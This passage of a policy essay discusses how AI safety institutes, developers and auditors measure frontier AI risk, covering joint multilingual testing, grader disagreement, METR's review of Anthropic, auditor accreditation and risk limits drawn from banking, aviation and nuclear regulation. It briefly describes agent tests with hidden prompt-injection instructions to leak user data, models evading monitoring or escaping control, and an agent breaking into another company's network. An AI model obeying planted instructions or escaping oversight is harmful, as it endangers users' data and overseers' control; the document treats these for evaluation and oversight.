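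In the reading test, the institutes deliberately used different instructions. The UK's basic instructions produced a score of 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The US had the model reason step by step, spent extra time improving the instructions, and got 82.7. The UK and US scores were 9.4 points apart, although each had a margin of error below half a point.

Only the US ran the third test, which it ran in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the examples of step-by-step reasoning were all in English, so part of the gap may be due to the test.

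The second exercise was mostly about grading. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 requests involving privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get past safeguards. Singapore gave the requests to two models. A third model graded the answers, and people at the institutes checked its grades. On average, they found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

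The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. They usually disagreed about answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair, the model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it. In Japanese, the share of disputed answers was larger than the 11-point average gap between the two models, so the choice of grader could in principle decide which model looks safer.

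Some disagreements between graders come from differences in national law. Canada's graders noticed that a request about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for piracy, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016, though it lasts until the end of 2035 in the UK. Two careful graders could therefore mark the same answer differently, so a standard has to specify which country's law to apply.

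The second exercise also included hacking tasks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the UK ran 800 attempts at one set of hacking tasks, in English and Korean, and 130,000 attempts at a set of questions from France. This time the members agreed on instructions and software beforehand, so they had much less work to do reconciling results afterwards.

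The third exercise tested agents, and every member except the United States took part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for help with fraud, and in others the request was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. The larger model handled 33% to 57% of tasks safely, depending on the language, and the smaller one 14% to 35%. Two AI graders disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

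People also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The final report gives the larger model's safety in English as 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's. The two countries may have treated tasks without a clear verdict differently.

Translation caused a less obvious error. In Farsi, agents often started a harmful task but didn't finish it. The Canadian team concluded that the agents were worse at using the translated tools, not more careful. If an agent gets a better safety score only because it fails at tasks, its score will fall again when it becomes more capable.

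In the hacking strand, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two models on 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each. They varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. On the easier set of tasks, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score by 39% but had no clear effect on the other, possibly because other settings were already limiting its randomness. South Korea found that temperature made no significant difference to the larger model's results in the fraud and leak tests. A standard therefore can't assume that a setting with no effect in one test will have none in another.

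The tasks themselves had faults. On the easier set, signs of technical problems appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task were to open a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was called encrypt.py, and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Shared software makes results more alike whether or not they are right, so laboratories that all used the same faulty task could agree on a score that was too low.

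The third exercise is still the latest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which examined the Network's work and was published in November, found no later one. It also found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models, while Kenya and Canada mostly translated, graded and analysed. It found no record of either country running a model. Kenya also wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The later exercises are therefore better evidence of agreement between graders than of agreement between laboratories. The clearest evidence on laboratories is still the 2024 trial run, in which three institutes tested one model on school maths.

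The Network turned to written guidance instead. In its July 2026 document for testers, NAAIMES says that scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. It is more flexible about instructions and settings, because a fixed instruction may suit one model and handicap another. It also advises testers to keep full records of each run, including the version of their code, and to compare a few early results with published scores, since a large gap can reveal a faulty set-up. Even at a temperature of zero, a model's answers can vary, for example because of how the company running it groups requests together. The advice is sensible, but it sets no target for how closely laboratories' results should agree and includes no programme to check whether they do.

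### What an AI version would need

The AI equivalent of the travelling weight would be a reference model that doesn't change. A downloadable model is the obvious choice, because each laboratory can keep a copy and check that it is identical to the others. Anyone who saved Llama 3.1 405B, for example, can still repeat the 2024 tests. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, it can change or disappear, making the tests impossible to repeat. To prevent this, the developer could promise to keep one version available to the institutes for, say, three years.

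Any reference model will become outdated, though. Laboratories that agree about a chatbot from 2024 may still disagree about an agent that works for hours with dozens of tools. The organisers would have to replace the model regularly, and test the old and new ones side by side for one round so that results from before and after the change can be compared.

The laboratories also have to use the same tasks and keep them secret. Testing a model on a developer's servers gives the developer a copy of every question, which may end up in the training data of the next model. Laboratories can avoid this with a downloaded reference model, which they can run on their own machines, but each extra laboratory that holds the questions is another place they could leak from. One solution is to write 1,000 tasks, use 200 in each round, and publish those afterwards. If a new model does much better on the published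 tasks than on equally hard secret ones, its training data probably included the published tasks.

Some tests, such as classified questions about nuclear or biological weapons, are too dangerous to send to nine other countries. Measurement institutes have a milder version of this problem. They can't compare every measurement, so they choose comparisons that use the main techniques. AI institutes could do the same with harmless chemistry or biology tasks that need similar tools and grading. This would be weaker evidence, since a laboratory may be good at ordinary chemistry tests but have nobody who can judge an answer about nerve agents. Two or three governments that already share secrets could compare the classified tests among themselves and publish only how far apart their results were.

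Agreeing on settings and graders is easier if the comparison has separate steps:

1. Every laboratory grades the same 200 stored answers.
2. Every laboratory runs the reference model with the same tasks and settings, and one team grades all the answers.
3. Every laboratory tries to get the model's best performance in its own way, within the same budget, and the same team grades the results.

Differences in the first step come from the graders. Differences in the second come mostly from software, hardware and chance, and any further differences in the third come mainly from elicitation. In 2024 the institutes had to work backwards from mismatched scores to find the causes. If the grader is an AI model, the organisers have to keep a fixed copy of it too, or the marks may change when the developer updates the model.

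The third step also needs an unusual reference value. For dangerous abilities, it should be the highest score that passes a check for cheating and for instructions tuned to the test questions. An average of good laboratories' results is often a reasonable reference in metrology, but weak elicitation lowers scores, so an average would make the laboratory with the best elicitation look inaccurate. For example, the three reading scores from 2024 average 77.8. Measured against that average, Singapore was almost exactly right and the US was the furthest off, although the US had shown what the model could do.

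The institutes would then have to publish their deviations under their own names. Some will hesitate, because a bad result would embarrass a government that relies on its institute's advice, and a developer could quote it when disputing an unwelcome finding. The 2024 report named each country next to its score, including the score that Singapore had to correct, so this is possible. A private practice round would help, as would publishing the cause of each deviation and whether the laboratory has fixed it.

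Long agent tests also cost far more than weighing a piece of steel, and the expense could keep out smaller institutes. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work. A cheaper arrangement from metrology would fit alongside this. Regional groups run their own comparisons, and a few laboratories take part in both the regional and the global one, which links the results. In this way, Kenya could run a smaller comparison with other African laboratories, using tasks in Kiswahili, one of the languages in which the AI graders were least reliable.

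## Deciding who carries out the assessment

The assessment could realistically be carried out by the developer, an independent auditor or a government institute. Even if every laboratory measured AI risk in the same way, the result would depend on the assessor, because a developer has an interest in low risk scores and an outsider may never see the strongest version of the model.

| | Developer | Independent auditor | Government institute |
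|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything, including unreleased models | Whatever a contract or law grants | Often voluntary, and only shortly before release |
| Expertise | Knows the model and its training best | Strong on some hazards, but qualified people are scarce | Can use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking |
| Conflict of interest | Profits from a low estimate of risk | May depend on the developer for fees or access | May favour its own country's companies, or want to use the model |
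| Secrecy | Can keep everything inside the company | Must keep secrets, and the developer may redact the report | Can handle classified evidence but may publish little |
| Cost | Lowest, since the staff and systems are in place | Higher, since auditors must learn each company's systems | Taxpayers usually pay, and several countries may repeat the same test |

Every assessment needs the developer, whose staff can test a model every week while they train it. Governments have weaknesses as assessors. In June 2026 a US executive order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to design classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The NSA has expertise that no private auditor can match, but it also hacks foreign networks, so it may welcome a model that is good at hacking.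 The order gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that had been testing models since the Biden administration. An international standard should therefore state the qualifications testers need, not name particular offices.

### What happened when banks measured their own risk

Banking supervisors once gave banks a large part in assessing their own risk, and have spent more than a decade trying to limit the consequences. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called *capital*, so that the owners take losses before depositors do. Its *capital ratio* is this capital divided by the sum of its loans and investments, each weighted by how risky the bank judges it to be.

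The central-bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich countries, founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and disrupted payments abroad. The Committee's first capital rules, from 1988, used fixed risk weights, so a loan to a solid company counted the same as a loan to a shaky one. In 2004 the Committee published new rules that let banks, with their supervisors' permission, base the weights for loans on their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default and how much the bank would then lose. The argument was that a bank knows its borrowers better than a regulator does, which is much like the argument for letting AI developers assess themselves. But a bank that estimated less risk needed less capital, so it could lend more with the same money.

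The Basel Committee later tested how far banks' estimates agreed by comparing how 32 large banks rated the same governments, banks and big companies (*Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, 2013). It estimated that the differences would move a capital ratio of 10% by less than one percentage point for 22 of the banks, but could move it by as much as two points in either direction for the outliers. With capital of 5, a ratio of 12% means a risk of about 42 and a ratio of 8% means 62.5, so the most cautious bank could see 50% more risk than the least cautious one in the same loans.

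The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky each one was. They disagreed most about governments, which seldom default and so leave little data. Stefan Ingves, the Basel Committee's chairman, said in its *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) that some variation between such models should be expected, but that the variation "warrants further attention". A similar exercise with 15 banks and an invented trading portfolio, published that January (Basel Committee, 2013), found roughly as much variation.

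This is a problem for AI, because there are even fewer past cases of the worst harms than of government defaults. Developers might agree that one model is more dangerous than another but disagree about whether either exceeds a limit.

The Committee couldn't have identified the problem from published figures alone, because up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights for credit came from real differences in what they owned. It could separate out the rest only by having banks rate the same borrowers. AI institutes could cheaply run a similar exercise by writing a file on an invented model, with test scores, safeguards and incident records, and asking every developer and auditor to estimate its risk. Nobody would have to reveal a secret, and the answers would show how much of the difference between real assessments comes from the assessors.

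### A floor under self-assessment

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a backstop. A bank can still use its own models, but the total risk it reports can't be lower than 72.5% of what the Committee's standard method gives. Suppose a bank has capital of 5 and assesses its own risk at 50:

own ratio = 5 ÷ 50 = 10%

If the standard method gives a risk of 100, the floor raises the bank's figure from 50 to 72.5:

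ratio with the floor = 5 ÷ 72.5 ≈ 6.9%

The bank appeared to be comfortably above the international minimum of 8% by its own calculation, but is now below it. To get back to 10%, it would need capital of 7.25. The supervisor doesn't have to find the mistake in the bank's model, or even show that there is one.

Countries have been slow to apply the floor. The EU started at 50% in 2025 and will raise it every year until it reaches 72.5% in 2030. The UK plans to start in January 2027 and also reach the full level in 2030. Canada's supervisor stopped at 67.5% in February 2025 and postponed further increases indefinitely. US regulators proposed a floor in 2023 but never put it into force. Even on the European schedule, the full floor will arrive 26 years after the 2004 rules. By the time the Committee agreed on it, banks had built their business around the lower figures, and a higher floor would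 cost some of them a lot of money. Drafters of an AI standard would do better to limit self-assessment from the start.

A floor on AI risk estimates could use ordered levels of expected loss. Suppose a common method puts a model's expected loss at $10 million to $100 million a year, and the developer's own assessment puts it under $1 million, two levels lower. The standard could let the developer's evidence lower the result by at most one level, so the model would be rated at $1 million to $10 million.

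One drawback is that a floor reduces the reward for a bank whose loans are unusually safe, and would do the same for a developer with unusually good safeguards. A floor also needs a standard method of assessment, which may be possible for hacking but not yet for loss of control. Assessing loss of control therefore depends more on outsiders who can look inside the company.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

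In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared this with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In the most thorough trial of this idea so far, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

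METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's access to unpublished material made a difference to its assessment. In August, Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR could also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public wording would fit 1.2 as well as 1.97, so readers of that version couldn't tell which was closer to the truth. *Anthropic is rapidly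 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

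The public got much less of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that they are mostly relying on METR's judgement, when they might otherwise have assumed that the report contained all the evidence.

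Anthropic's reason is fair, since details of how to train models faster would help its rivals. But a company could use the same right to hide something embarrassing. How much it needs to hide also depends on what is being assessed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redactions were important to its conclusions. The speed of a company's research is probably closer to its trade secrets than that risk is.

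A standard could have a government institute read the full assessment and confirm that the public conclusions follow from it. Redactions that protect a commercial lead could also expire after about a year, when the secrets are worth less.

Some critics don't think METR can do this job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

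The record on independence is better than this suggests. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. In November it published another unwelcome finding while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Gyges is right about authority, though. A bank supervisor can make a bank hold more capital, whereas METR can only publish its findings, within limits that Anthropic agreed to.

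### Auditors by the end of December

Six AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised to hire outside auditors. In September 2026 they signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In early December the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced the first deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

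A company could meet this deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, before the auditor has examined anything. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies must hire an auditor a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for putting minimum internal standards for their controls in place. The auditors may therefore have to start without any rules and then check each developer against rules it wrote itself, whereas an accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules that the company didn't write.

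*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) suggests that talk of "auditing" AI companies may be premature, because the companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a good reason to call much of the present work investigation. It is also a reason to write the standard, since a required baseline, test budget and list of assumptions would give an auditor something definite to check. Until such a standard exists, outsiders should do some assessment of their own as well as reviewing the developer's.

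In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft, which isn't one of the six, calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Developers would still evaluate their own models, and qualified third parties would assess them independently, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Microsoft argues that the newest models may have unfamiliar abilities, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that are especially useful for testing them.

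Compulsory testing would prevent companies from withdrawing an assessor's access. It would need a new legal basis in the United States, because the June order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Time would also be short. The order's voluntary scheme gives the government a model for up to 30 days before release, while METR needed eleven weeks to answer two questions about one company. A government with the power to hold back a release could use that power for political ends or to favour domestic companies.

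Microsoft's division of work still seems the best available. The developer would carry out the full assessment. An auditor would check it, repeat a sample of the tests and add some of its own. Government institutes would test only the most capable models, and mainly for weapons and hacking, where classified knowledge helps most. Their results could also supply the standard method that a floor requires.

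### What an auditor must be given

The company being assessed holds most of what an auditor needs, so a standard should list what the company must provide. Otherwise each auditor has to negotiate for it with a client who can refuse.

- **The private risk assessment**, with its calculations and every draft redaction. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public would miss.
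- **The strongest models**, including those that only employees use, in versions with and without safeguards. The auditor also needs the models' raw reasoning, which all four companies provided for METR's early 2026 exercise.
- **The safeguards themselves**, with permission to attack them.
- **Original records** of tests, training and incidents, including the test runs that the developer left out of its report.
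- **Private interviews** with staff the auditor chooses, and protection for anyone who speaks frankly.
- **Time and computing power**, agreed before the work starts and enough to repeat the most important tests.
- **The right to publish** a conclusion the developer dislikes, and to disclose what the developer removed.

The contract should also guarantee the auditor access for a set period, perhaps two years, and let the developer end it early only for misconduct and only if it publishes the reason. Otherwise, the auditor might hold back criticism for fear of losing access.

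All this access creates a security risk, because an auditor with a model that lacks safeguards is a target for thieves, and each additional auditor adds another target. Working on the developer's premises and machines reduces the risk, but it also lets the developer watch what the auditor looks at. For the most dangerous models, this drawback is probably worth accepting, provided the auditor keeps its own notes elsewhere.

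### Accrediting the auditors

Accreditation means that a recognised body checks the organisations that carry out assessments. National accreditation bodies already do this for testing laboratories under the standard ISO/IEC 17025, which covers staff competence, equipment and records, among other things. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, is for firms that certify companies' AI management systems. But a company with excellent management procedures can still have a model that helps people make pathogens, and a firm that is good at judging those procedures may know nothing about that danger.

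AI auditors should need separate accreditation for each hazard, and a practical exam would show more than reviewing their paperwork. The organisers could write a risk report for a reference model and plant ten faults in it, such as failed tests left out of the report, instructions tuned to the final test questions, or a baseline that changes halfway through. They could also train a hidden bad behaviour into the model. A candidate would be worth hiring after finding nine of the ten faults, but not after finding only three. Candidates should also be given a sound report, because otherwise someone who criticises everything would pass.

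A standard should include separate rules on evaluators' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic was working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A consulting firm may also earn money by helping its clients use the models it evaluates, so the standard should limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from all its business with one developer, not just from audit fees.

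People also move between these jobs. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), on how to check developers' claims under California's law, notes that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI. Such moves are not improper, but an auditor who hopes to work for a client may go easy on it. A one-year wait before auditors can join a former client would help.

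Very strict independence rules could leave too few people to do the work. METR's study took about 27 weeks of one person's time. Covering four hazards at each of the six companies twice a year would take 48 such studies, or about 25 people working every week of the year. The companies are among the world's richest and can easily afford 25 salaries, but there may not be 25 people who have the skills, have no ties to any developer and don't already have a job testing AI.

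METR avoids charging fees by relying on donations, which may not be enough to fund audits on this scale. It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for the accrediting body to assign the auditors, so that an auditor couldn't lose its next contract by writing a critical report. That body should also be independent of the developers. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the White House may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards. If that organisation also accredited auditors, developers would be choosing who oversees their auditors. Other countries would be more likely to accept a public body's accreditation, particularly if they used the same exam.

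### Signs that an audit has failed

The first thing to look for in an audit report is who chose its scope. A developer could hire an auditor to examine biological risks, where its safeguards are strong, a month after one of its agents broke into another company's network. The report could be accurate, and the public would still take it as evidence that the whole model is safe. A standard should set a minimum scope that the client can't reduce but the auditor can add to.

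A long run of clean audits by the same auditor is also suspicious. If one risk report in five has a serious fault, a competent auditor would find nothing wrong in 20 independent reports only about 1% of the time (0.8^20). A single clean audit is little evidence either way, so accrediting bodies should publish each auditor's findings across all its clients.

Readers can more easily spot gaps in an auditor's access if the audit report has to list what the auditor saw. An auditor who has read a description of a filter but never tried to get past it hasn't tested whether the filter works. An audit that covers only released models would have missed the internal model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

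Even a thorough audit does little good if the developer ignores its findings. A standard could require the developer to reply in writing to each serious finding within 30 days, stating what it will change or why it disagrees. The standard could also require the auditor to check at the next visit whether the developer actually made the changes.

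## Setting the limit of acceptable risk

An auditor can check how a developer estimated a risk, but can't tell whether the risk is too high until someone has set a limit. One option is a *risk limit*, a cap on how much harm people will accept in a given period, such as $10 million in expected losses a year. AI developers mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known virus, at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or withhold the model.

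### What a capability threshold leaves out

A capability threshold is much easier to apply than a risk limit because testers can measure a model's abilities before its release, while harm depends on what people do with the model afterwards. But a capability threshold can put models in the wrong order of risk, as in this invented example, where the threshold is 50% on a hacking test.

| | Model A | Model B |
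|---|---|---|
| Score on the hacking test | 45% | 60% |
| Who can use it | Anyone | 200 vetted companies |
| Attempted attacks with it per year | 100,000 | 10 |
| Rise in the success rate | 0.1 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Extra successful attacks per year | 100 | 0.2 |
| Extra loss, at $50,000 per attack | $5 million | $10,000 |

Only Model B would need stronger safeguards, although Model A causes 500 times the loss.

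A capability threshold also stays the same when the harm from a given ability changes. If hospitals repair their software, a model with the same hacking ability does less harm. A threshold also can't limit the total harm from many models. If ten developers each release a model just below it, all ten pass, however much total damage the models do. Governments could divide a risk limit among the ten developers, which they can't do with a limit on ability.

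Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggested a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for everyday decisions. This keeps the practical advantage of capability thresholds and gives outsiders a way to argue that one is set at the wrong level.

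Published frameworks rarely include the first step. OpenAI's governance framework covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This specifies a severity but no probability, so a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance of such an incident both fit the description. The company estimates probabilities for three of its four risk categories and promises not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above "acceptable" levels, but the framework gives no figure for what is acceptable.

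### One in a billion flight hours

Aircraft regulators have a numerical limit, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains its origin in AMC 25.1309, a guidance document on the systems of large aeroplanes. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aeroplane's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, and regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. The limit was therefore one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours.

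Nobody could check a design against this total until engineers had analysed every system together. Regulators therefore assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary, but the other two came from accident records covering many millions of flight hours. With those records, regulators could start from the existing level of safety and avoid the harder question of how many deaths air travel was worth, but AI has no such record for its worst harms.

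Even in aviation, nobody can test directly whether a part meets the limit. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 67 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the rates of individual components. If three systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if they share a power supply, one fault can disable all three. A developer that multiplied the failure rates of three AI safeguards would face the same problem, since one cleverly worded request might get past all of them.

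In addition to the number, regulators require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. They set no failure rate for software errors because nobody knows how to calculate one. Instead, they demand stricter development and checking where an error would do more harm. AI models are closer to software than to hydraulic pumps, so the approach to software may be the more useful precedent.

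A limit also doesn't protect people if the assessor puts a failure in the wrong severity category. Boeing judged that a fault in a flight-control feature of its 737 MAX would be less than catastrophic. The one-in-a-billion limit and the ban on single failures therefore didn't apply, and the feature could act on a reading from one sensor. The feature contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

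### Core damage in nuclear reactors

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, set targets for reactor accidents in *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (revised in 1999). Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than about once in 10,000 years of operation at an existing plant, and no more than once in 100,000 years at a future one. At existing plants, measures to contain an accident should make large releases of radioactive material at least ten times rarer than severe core damage.

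These targets rest partly on engineers' judgement of what a well-run plant could achieve. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead based its limit on deaths, deciding that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Accidents of all kinds killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit came to 5 in 10 million a year. The Commission later adopted a supporting target of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, because engineers can calculate the frequency of core damage more reliably than the number of deaths.

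Core damage is therefore a stand-in for harm, much as a capability threshold is. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 badly damaged a core but killed nobody, because the building around the reactor held. But nuclear engineers have worked out the steps from a damaged core to a leak to people's exposure, and can estimate how often each one follows. AI developers can't yet do this for the steps from a model's score on a virology test to an epidemic.

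The regulators had very few accidents to learn from, but they had plenty of records of pumps, valves and generators failing, which they could combine to estimate the risk for a whole plant. In 1975 the US *Reactor Safety Study* used this method to estimate one case of core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years. The world has since accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged five cores. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, a rate two and a half times the advisory group's target for existing plants. Some of those reactors were built before the target was set, but three of the five failed after the same tsunami, and shared causes like this are easy to underestimate.

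A limit for each plant also allows more accidents as the number of plants grows. With 400 reactors that just meet the target of one in 10,000, the world should expect a damaged core every 25 years on average. Drafters who set a limit for each AI model would face the same problem, and the number of models is growing much faster than the number of reactors.

### How developers define one dangerous ability

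According to the Frontier Model Forum, AI developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. Their definitions for biological weapons look similar but differ when applied. The table paraphrases OpenAI's second tier and texts that three other developers published in 2025.

| Developer | Who gets help | What crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat |
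| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain such a weapon and also deploy it |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale in set scenarios |
| xAI | Anyone who asks | Answering at least 1 in 20 forbidden requests |

A model that can teach a biology graduate to grow a known virus but cannot help spread it would cross OpenAI's threshold, but arguably not Anthropic's. Whether it crossed Google DeepMind's would depend on how much harm the company's assessors expected, which makes that definition the closest of the four to a risk limit. xAI's threshold measures a safeguard, so the model could pass by refusing to answer questions about the virus, however capable it was.

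The EU Code of Practice leaves these differences in place because each developer chooses its own *risk tiers*. Developers must define tiers for every systemic risk they identify, or other criteria where tiers don't suit the risk. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. Developers may add estimates of risk or of how the model tends to behave. They must also allow a safety margin and justify how they decide what risk is acceptable.

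OpenAI's tiers for cyberattacks still leave room for disagreement. One way a model can reach the second tier is by being able to automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The third tier includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. One assessor might consider an office network with up-to-date software reasonably hardened, while another might also require staff watching for intruders. A standard could settle this by requiring every developer to use the same reference network.

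A model reaches the third tier for loss of control only if it is so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" that it is escaping human control. A developer with poor monitoring might therefore see nothing wrong and conclude that its model belongs in a lower tier. OpenAI partly deals with this by sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule out that it has. A standard should make this compulsory, since it gives developers a reason to run better tests.

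Crossing a risk threshold doesn't necessarily halt work on a model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's response included monitoring all of Astra's activity and requiring an alignment test before more employees could use it, according to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

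### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which concerns a doubling of the pace at which capabilities improve, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In an earlier version of the filing, it had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

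The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

A forecast is a reasonable basis for this kind of threshold. If AI is doubling the speed of research, a developer that waits for proof from a finished model has less time to prepare for the next one. But outsiders can't test a forecast the way they can test a model. METR's rough estimate of a twofold speed-up, published five days before the filing, gives some independent support. A standard that allows forecasts should require developers to record them with dates and probabilities, so that auditors can later check how accurate they were.

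### Limits based on predicting text

In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed a very different kind of limit. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models acquire this skill in *pretraining*, the first and longest-established stage of training. To calculate perplexity, testers look at the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

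perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of those probabilities)

If a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called *pretraining loss*, which always rises and falls with perplexity.

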